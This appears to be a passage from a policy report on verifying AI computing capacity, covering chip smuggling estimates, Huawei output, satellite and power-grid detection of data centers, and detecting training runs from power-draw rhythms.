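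In 1956, American intelligence learned that the first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, so the single-reactor estimate was closer at the start. But by the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts, more than even the calcium-based estimate. Lowenhaupt regrets ignoring a provision for "the possibility of being doubled" in the plans for a Soviet plant that would make calcium chloride, the raw material for calcium.

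The analysts also misjudged the program's timing. They thought the first Soviet research reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, but it had been running since Christmas Day 1946. In February 1947, the Soviet Union sent Bitterfeld more realistic purity limits, which it could set because it now had a working reactor. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to a smaller experiment.

Bitterfeld became less informative as the Soviet Union built its own plants. Calcium distillation there stopped for about a year from mid-1948, which analysts took to mean that a Soviet distillation plant had started up. The United States had also blocked shipments of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt doubts that this delayed the Soviet bomb much, but thinks it pushed Soviet industry to make more of its own equipment. British and American officers also prepared to contaminate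 the calcium with a neutron-absorbing form of boron, but dropped the plan after the Soviet test.

### The factories behind an AI chip

Most AI chips depend on a handful of companies. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

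*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from these factories to a monitored data center. It also argues that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. But two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, now also make some HBM. Epoch AI estimates that their 2026 output is enough for about 240,000 chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Foreign inspectors could not follow those chips without China's consent.

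### Who owns the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million trace to named companies and 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. These figures come from Epoch AI and count H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, one Google chip counts as about 2.3. Older chips count for less than one each.

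The 1.12 million for China appears to leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 would bring China to about 1.8 million. Most of those chips were probably counted under "other" before, so that category would shrink.

The count also covers only chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's total a year earlier. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

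Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use.

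### Chips smuggled to China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. In December 2026, he acknowledged that chips had reached China illegally, as Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reports.

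Prosecutors had already exposed several cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the largest, in which the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China. In a smaller case, a plea agreement indicated that 1,776 H100s had reached China.

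Import records raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found that the company's complex ownership may have links to China, though the missing 50,000 chips may not all have gone there.

Such cases cover only part of the trade, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it adjusted the known diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of illicit sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, which it combined into a single estimate of 660,000.

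| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are broadly compatible but not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, whose stock figures it called patchy and probably unreliable.

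The biggest unknown is how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI estimates that investigators and journalists have uncovered between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. Without any correction for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 3 million if 10% have been uncovered and 375,000 if 80% have.

Trade statistics offer a partly separate check, since both the exporting and the importing country record a shipment. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because countries often differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country.

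### Estimating Huawei's output from its memory

China also makes its own AI chips, and outsiders estimate their number much as analysts once estimated Soviet uranium, by finding the scarcest ingredient. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI identifies that ingredient as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It adds up the chips that each source of HBM could support, and its central estimate is 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

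| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together, these chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share would reach 6%. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips supports the total chip count but not the mix of chips.

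The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to the Hudson Institute. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. If one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit arithmetic, the estimate comes to roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Both groups find that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but they disagree considerably about how much computing power China is adding.

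As with calcium from Bitterfeld, this method will work less well once the foreign supplier is no longer involved. Huawei's older chips contained memory from South Korea and processors from TSMC, and these parts left records abroad. Chips made entirely in China leave far fewer foreign records, and Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow through 2030.

### Rented computing abroad

A company can also use chips it never imports. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and bring the models home. Fortune (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Malaysia was looking into the case. The engineers' company had earlier rented computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware.

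A shipment record would correctly show those chips in Malaysia. American export rules generally allow such rentals, with some restrictions on the customer and the purpose, so there may be no smuggling to find. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent commercially. That is the most Chinese companies could have rented from that stock, and they probably use only a small part of it.

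A chip buyer based in the United States may have foreign owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two California companies that buy from Nvidia have Chinese owners.

### Sixteen chips and a satellite company

Chip users sometimes reveal what their chips are for. In July 2025, researchers at Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 imaging satellites, published *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on five AI models for analyzing satellite images. The models were trained on 15 million images with a resolution of 0.75 meters and can classify scenes, pick out objects and detect changes. The paper lists "national security surveillance" among the satellites' uses and reports using 16 Nvidia A800 chips for 150 days.

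On 3 December 2026, CNBC connected this paper to the war between Iran and the United States. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarizes the paper's findings. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly paid about $36.6 million for control of a satellite from the network and used it to watch American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China's foreign ministry denied an earlier *Financial Times* report of the deal. The United States imposed sanctions on Chang Guang in May 2026, accusing it of supplying images that helped Iranian military operations.

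The records don't establish that Iran used the AI models on those images, as The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) also notes. The purchase also doesn't appear to have been illegal. After the first export controls, Nvidia designed the A800 for China with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. The United States didn't restrict it until October 2023. It is unclear when Chang Guang bought its chips, but Nvidia said it had followed the rules.

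Shipment data would never have singled out this buyer, because sixteen A800s amount to about 5 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide. At 40% of their peak rate, they would have completed about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in 150 days, and a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs nearly 400 times as much. The paper revealed what the chips were for, but only because the company chose to publish it. CNBC reported the connection some 17 months later. A company expecting scrutiny could leave its hardware out of its papers.

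### Checking where chips are

On the day of CNBC's report, Huang told a US Senate committee that "knowing the end users is a very complicated problem" and that Nvidia had no system for identifying them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026) reports that by then the US government had blacklisted Megaspeed, and Nvidia was reviewing whether some shipments involving Taiwan complied with American rules.

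One remedy is to have chips report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that proves its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer takes t milliseconds,

distance ≤ 100 t kilometers

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of it. An answer from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key. Switching off or disconnecting the chip reveals only that something may be wrong.

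Governments and companies have moved toward closer checks on AI chips. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location checks on export-controlled AI chips. Nvidia plans to require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, according to The Defiant. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations.

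On-site inspections have not always prevented smuggling. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese electrical-appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Automatic location checks would be harder to fool, but a chip in Malaysia would still report its true location while a customer in China used it remotely. The White House is reportedly seeking separate limits on remote access.

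### A ceiling on capacity

An observer who can count a country's chips can estimate the largest training run it could complete. Suppose that at the end of 2025 China had 1.12 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, plus the 290,000 to 1.6 million that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in, for a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million. If every chip worked on the same model for 100 days at 40% of its peak rate, the run would reach about 5 to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The smuggling estimate varies more than fivefold, but the largest possible run varies only about twofold.

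No Chinese developer could come close to that ceiling, because the chips belong to many companies, are in different places and are mostly used for other work. However, Chinese companies could raise the ceiling by renting computing power. Renting 5% of the 9 million H100-equivalents on the market would give them another 450,000. More efficient algorithms would also let them do more with the same computation.

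A ceiling is more useful for ruling things out. A company with 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so an observer who was sure of that number could rule out a three-month run of that size. Being sure would require knowing about every site the company used.

Neither a count of AI chips nor an order for them shows what the owner uses them for. Google and Meta use the same kinds of chips to recommend videos, choose advertisements and train frontier models. Soviet orders for calcium, by contrast, specified a purity that made sense only for a reactor, so the orders revealed what the calcium was for.

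## Finding AI data centers from satellites and power grids

A chip count gives a total for a company or a country, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Large numbers of chips need equipment for electricity, cooling and backup power, and much of it stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can use the photographs to estimate a data center's computing capacity, much as analysts in 1958 used cooling towers to estimate the heat from a Siberian reactor. The method works poorly for small sites, which look like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records can reveal some small sites, but only to someone with access to the power grid.

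### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. If the lead names only a county, they search free, low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land and then look at sharper images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized the site because its buildings resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

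A data center's main building can look like a warehouse, but three kinds of equipment help analysts tell the two apart. Cooling units with large fans on top sit on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Factories and hospitals may have some of this equipment too, so analysts look for all three together.

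In the United States, local permits give details that photographs can't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company has to apply for an air quality permit, which lists how many generators it plans and how powerful they are. Companies often buy enough backup power to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers.

### From fans to chips

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The analysts then calculate

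IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computers and their network. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the whole site's peak demand, the analysts usually multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

The next step converts power into chips:

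number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × network and other overhead)

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and an eight-H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the network and other equipment, for a total of about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. This is higher than the 1 kilowatt that an H100 and its share of a server typically draw, because the building must be able to supply the maximum. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, a building with 79 megawatts of IT power could hold about 54,000 H100s.

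Analysts rarely know which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI infers the chip type from its estimates of which company bought which chips and when, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

### Google Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI used these figures in a model to estimate that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by standard conversions.

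This close match supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but converting that estimate into computing capacity is less certain. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and total site power, so with the usual multiplier of 1.2, the building would have 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter equipment. An estimate based on the towers alone would be more than twice the listed IT power.

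Satellite images first show land being cleared in November 2021. Analysts can't see when the computers start running, so they estimate it from construction progress. They estimate that the first building began operating in April 2024, six months after its roof was complete. They expect a fourth and a fifth building because Google has cleared enough land for them.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
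|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 megawatts | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 megawatts | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 megawatts | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 megawatts | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 megawatts | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same amount of power, because Google's newer chips do more computation per watt. An observer who estimated the power correctly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could be badly wrong about capacity. Analysts of Soviet enrichment had the same problem when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion.

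### How accurate and complete the directory is

According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The errors were smaller when the analysts could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but the analysts had partly tuned the model to those figures, so the test favors the model. A further analysis suggests that about 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

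Analysts can make larger errors if they misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't estimate their capacity, although each can house tens of thousands of chips.

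Combining several sources gives a better estimate of power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six, including direct reports of power capacity and its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The directory has grown quickly. In November 2025, it covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. By then the directory listed 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

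Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, so the half missing from its data isn't necessarily hidden. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's capacity.

### A Chinese site

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better test of what outsiders can learn about a foreign rival. In October 2023, after an official ceremony, workers began clearing land in three zones at once. Only two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI chips.

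In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's analysts judged when each building started working by looking for spinning fans, water vapor above the towers, and cars parked outside. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different times, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks in the image, which the analysts saw at three buildings. They estimate that the site had 170 megawatts of IT power by August 2026 and held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in the United States.

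The analysts could not have reached that figure from images alone, so they also used company disclosures, the efficiency of Huawei's chips and a report that about 76% of the area's racks were in use. For a fourth building, they relied on a local government notice that construction had passed its final check. If China stopped publishing such information, outsiders could still see the buildings and cooling towers but would know less about the chips inside.

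### Announcements that images contradicted

Companies sometimes exaggerate their progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee.

In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman that would open by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so work had begun. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed large stretches of bare ground where the foundations were unfinished. The steel frame did not near completion until August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures." Its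 original opening date was also wrong, and the April announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power its Colossus data center. By April 2025, photographs taken on a flight made for that purpose showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The study argues that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines, but residents and campaigners already knew where the site was and were concerned about it.

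The Memphis study also tested estimates of power. An analyst inferred that a new substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the same size as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's later announcement supported this estimate. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with an expected capacity of 300 megawatts.

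Both locations were already public when these studies began. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs better for following construction than for finding unknown data centers, whose buildings may look too ordinary. Sites also change less visibly once construction ends. The federation suggests thermal infrared images, which record heat and might show whether a site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take such images with a resolution of 3.5 meters.

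### Below 10 megawatts

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested how well a computer program could recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that the program can't detect small sites. If its true success rate for them were 50%, it would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

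The equipment gives a better reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling needed by data centers of three sizes with the cooling in other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
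| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Common at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | Similar units on 43% of American commercial buildings |

The largest of these data centers has more cooling equipment than is usual for a building its size. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. The smallest data center fits entirely in a 12-meter shipping container.

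These comparisons assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. An owner who is could weaken or disguise some of the signs, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

A site just below the threshold can do a great deal of computing. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak rate would complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about a month. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, 10 megawatts would support roughly 40,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. The amount of computing that satellites can miss will grow as chips improve, even if their ability to detect data centers doesn't change.

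### False alarms

An image classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still produce far more false alarms than discoveries, because almost no buildings contain secret data centers. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to hold a small data center, and 20 of them contain secret ones. A classifier that flags 80% of the secret sites and 1% of the other buildings would flag 16 secret sites and about 10,000 others. Only about one in 600 flagged buildings would contain a secret data center.

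Adding independent evidence quickly improves these odds. For example, investigators could next check which flagged buildings draw steady power day and night, and then which of those have unexplained purchases of servers or network equipment. The percentages below are invented.

| Test | Secret sites that pass | Innocent buildings that pass | Secret sites left | Innocent buildings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
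| Satellite image | 80% | 1% | 16 | 10,000 |
| Steady electricity use | 90% | 2% | 14 | 200 |
| Unexplained purchases | 70% | 1% | 10 | 2 |

After all three tests, most of the remaining buildings are secret sites. But the procedure misses half of the original 20 secret sites, because each test misses some and investigators keep only the buildings that pass all three. It would work well for choosing where to send inspectors but poorly for showing that no secret sites remain.

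The calculation also assumes that errors in one test are unrelated to errors in the others. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling units and uses electricity all night, so it could pass the first two tests for the same reason. If 20% of the innocent buildings with suspicious cooling also had steady electricity use, 2,000 would pass the second test instead of 200. About 20 would then remain after the last test, twice the number of secret sites.

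Nuclear inspectors combine evidence more flexibly. About once a year, the IAEA evaluates a state's nuclear program by comparing what the state reports, what inspectors measure, and what the agency learns from news, trade data, satellite images and other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the system's strength to this cross-checking. A contradiction between sources can lead to further questions even when no single source looks alarming.

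The IAEA's software searches news reports, scientific papers and social media for nuclear keywords twice a day and tags the results by country and facility. Analysts then check the results and discard the irrelevant ones. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI, which researchers could build without permission from any government or company. Full inventories of the hardware in each data center, by contrast, would require an authority that could demand them. The database would help investigators compare evidence about known companies, but it would contain little about a small site that nobody had written about.

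### A small site on the power grid

Developers can split a training run across many sites by giving each site its own copy of the model, letting the sites train separately for a while, and then combining their results over the internet. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an AI treaty that would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. A developer could try to break such a treaty by linking many of these small clusters.

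In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examines whether the American power grid would reveal a cluster of 16 H100s, starting with how much electricity it needs. The chips and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds about 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. That is about 20 times the average American household's draw, so a cluster hidden in an ordinary home would be conspicuous.

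A 25-kilowatt load is less unusual on a commercial meter, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than that on average. But a training site runs around the clock, whereas most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is typically about half their peak. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only 6 had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

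If the same proportion held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 ordinary ones would look like training sites. Inspectors could visit that many, since the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, does about 30,000 inspections a year. The true number is uncertain because the sample is mainly university and public buildings. In a simulation of the national building stock, almost no buildings used electricity that steadily.

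Utilities already look for customers with unusually high electricity use. Court filings indicate that Sacramento's utility helped police search for cannabis growers by giving them lists of homes that used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month. That threshold equals an average of 3.8 kilowatts, about one-seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw.

Grid operators could also look for the jump in demand when a site switches on. In tests with recordings from a university campus, the jump from a 16-chip site was detectable at one building's meter in at least 98% of trials. At the campus's main supply, which carries roughly 5 megawatts, ordinary changes in demand often masked it. False alarms are also a problem, because the United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighborhoods. Parshall calculates that one false alarm a day on each would total about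 6 million a month.

### Stolen power in British Columbia

BC Hydro, British Columbia's provincial utility, has searched for thousands of small hidden loads. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from it. Parshall estimates from police records that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster, and that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak. There may have been only 1,200 to 1,700 if growers also used large amounts of power for ventilation and cooling.

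BC Hydro installed smart meters and analyzed their readings for signs of theft. It also began comparing the energy flowing into each feeder with the total billed to customers. Investigators used unexplained gaps to decide which part of the grid to search. By December 2015, the utility had 9,116 measuring points, most of them on equipment it already owned. BC Hydro says the smart-meter program reduced theft by more than 80%.

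Comparing feeders with bills explains only part of the drop in theft, which began in 2012, before the utility introduced the feeder system in 2014 and 2015. The method also detects only stolen electricity, so it would miss a secret data center whose operator pays the bill, because the feeder and meter readings would match.

### Behind a larger customer's meter

A small data center is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory, hospital or other large customer. Parshall assumes that it could go unnoticed behind a host that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide a 16-chip cluster in this way. Electricity records can't show which of them have one, so inspectors would have to visit some at random.

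They wouldn't need to visit them all, because finding one cluster would expose the project. If S secret clusters sit among N possible hosts, the number of visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S))

A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would need about 131 clusters to finish in two years, assuming the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. With 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would need about 5,300 visits over the two years, or about 2,650 a year. The table gives Parshall's results for other cases.

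| Size of run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year | 2,048-chip sites | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

Larger training runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and each site adds another chance of discovery. Building bigger sites doesn't help the developer much, because a 2,048-chip site uses 3.3 megawatts and fewer than a thousand American electricity customers are large enough to hide it. The hardest case for inspectors is a run of 10²⁵ FLOP divided among 13 small sites.

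These figures are optimistic in several ways. They assume that inspectors know the size of the sites they are looking for. Without knowing this, inspectors would need about 40,000 visits a year to find the 10²⁵ run and 6,700 to find the 10²⁶ run. If inspectors had only a 50% chance of finding the chips when they visited the right building, the number of visits would at least double.

The calculation also assumes that electricity records reveal every cluster behind a smaller host. A simple test for lasting increases in monthly electricity use missed 17% to 26% of these clusters, and allowing for the missed ones would roughly double the number of visits again. Better tests might reduce that number, but nobody has yet measured their error rates.

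Dispersing a project creates another risk for its organizers, because more people might reveal it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster would need a technician about once a year. A project with 131 hosts would also involve owners, electricians and internet providers.

### What a foreign service could see

Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own country with grid data it can trust. A foreign intelligence service would have neither the meter readings nor the right to send inspectors. It might get some records through spies or hacking, but monitoring hundreds of thousands of customers would require continuous access to a rival's utilities.

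If a state lacks that access, satellites are the main physical method that Koopmanschap and Barten consider usable without the other state's cooperation. Aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, so a foreign service could not easily repeat the Memphis flight. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a country. Most of a training run's distinctive network traffic stays inside the data center.

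A foreign intelligence service could therefore expect to find most unconcealed data centers above 10 megawatts, follow their construction, and estimate their power to within a factor of about two. For smaller sites, it would rely mainly on informants, intercepted communications and purchase records. The CIA estimated the power supply of the Verkh-Neyvinsk enrichment plant from outside, but that plant used about 35,000 times as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster.

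The host government would have much better information. In 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI data centers, uses large amounts of electricity around the clock, and ordered officials to look for abnormal power use. The state grid company's branch in Sichuan identified 26 projects for closure. Even so, Cambridge researchers whom Parshall cites found that China's share of Bitcoin mining rose from almost nothing in August 2021 to 22% in September, which they interpreted as a sign of substantial underground mining. It isn't clear how much of this the authorities failed to detect and how much they tolerated.

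If the government itself ran the secret AI project, it would control the electricity records that might reveal the project. It might not need to scatter the chips among small buildings, because it could use part of a large commercial data center that foreign satellites had already photographed. Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing.

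## Telling AI training from ordinary computing by power draw

A known data center looks the same whether it is answering customers' requests or training a new model. Determining which it is doing is a question of correctness, like determining whether a declared reactor is making extra plutonium.

In 2026, several research teams tested whether electrical measurements could distinguish AI training from ordinary computing. A large training run makes a site's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, often about once a second, while serving customers normally doesn't.

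### Why training has a rhythm

Thousands of chips train a frontier model by repeating the same step. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results and wait.

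Because the chips pause at almost the same time, the changes in their power draw add up across the site. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths these swings, an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds, and a site's might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. Scher and Thiergart note that Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1.

Inference has bursts of activity too, such as when a chip reads a new prompt. But requests arrive at random moments and take different amounts of work, and servers handling separate requests have no reason to wait for each other. Their ups and downs therefore partly cancel out. If N chips each vary by an amount a, then

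synchronized swing = N × a

typical independent swing = √N × a

With 10,000 chips that each vary by 100 watts, the synchronized swing is 1 megawatt and the independent one is only about 10 kilowatts.

The American utility Dominion has recorded a rhythm of this kind from outside a data center. In their review *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) describe a year of grid measurements in which power cycled about once every 2.5 seconds. The long record showed that the swings came from the data center's workload, although they had at first looked like a stability problem on the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam don't say whether that workload was AI training.

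### Following a drifting rhythm

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether inspectors could detect training with one meter on a site's power supply. Operators keep measurements from large sites private, so the researchers simulated a site. One large job accounts for 90% of the site's peak computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the rest. The detector must determine whether the large job is training or inference.

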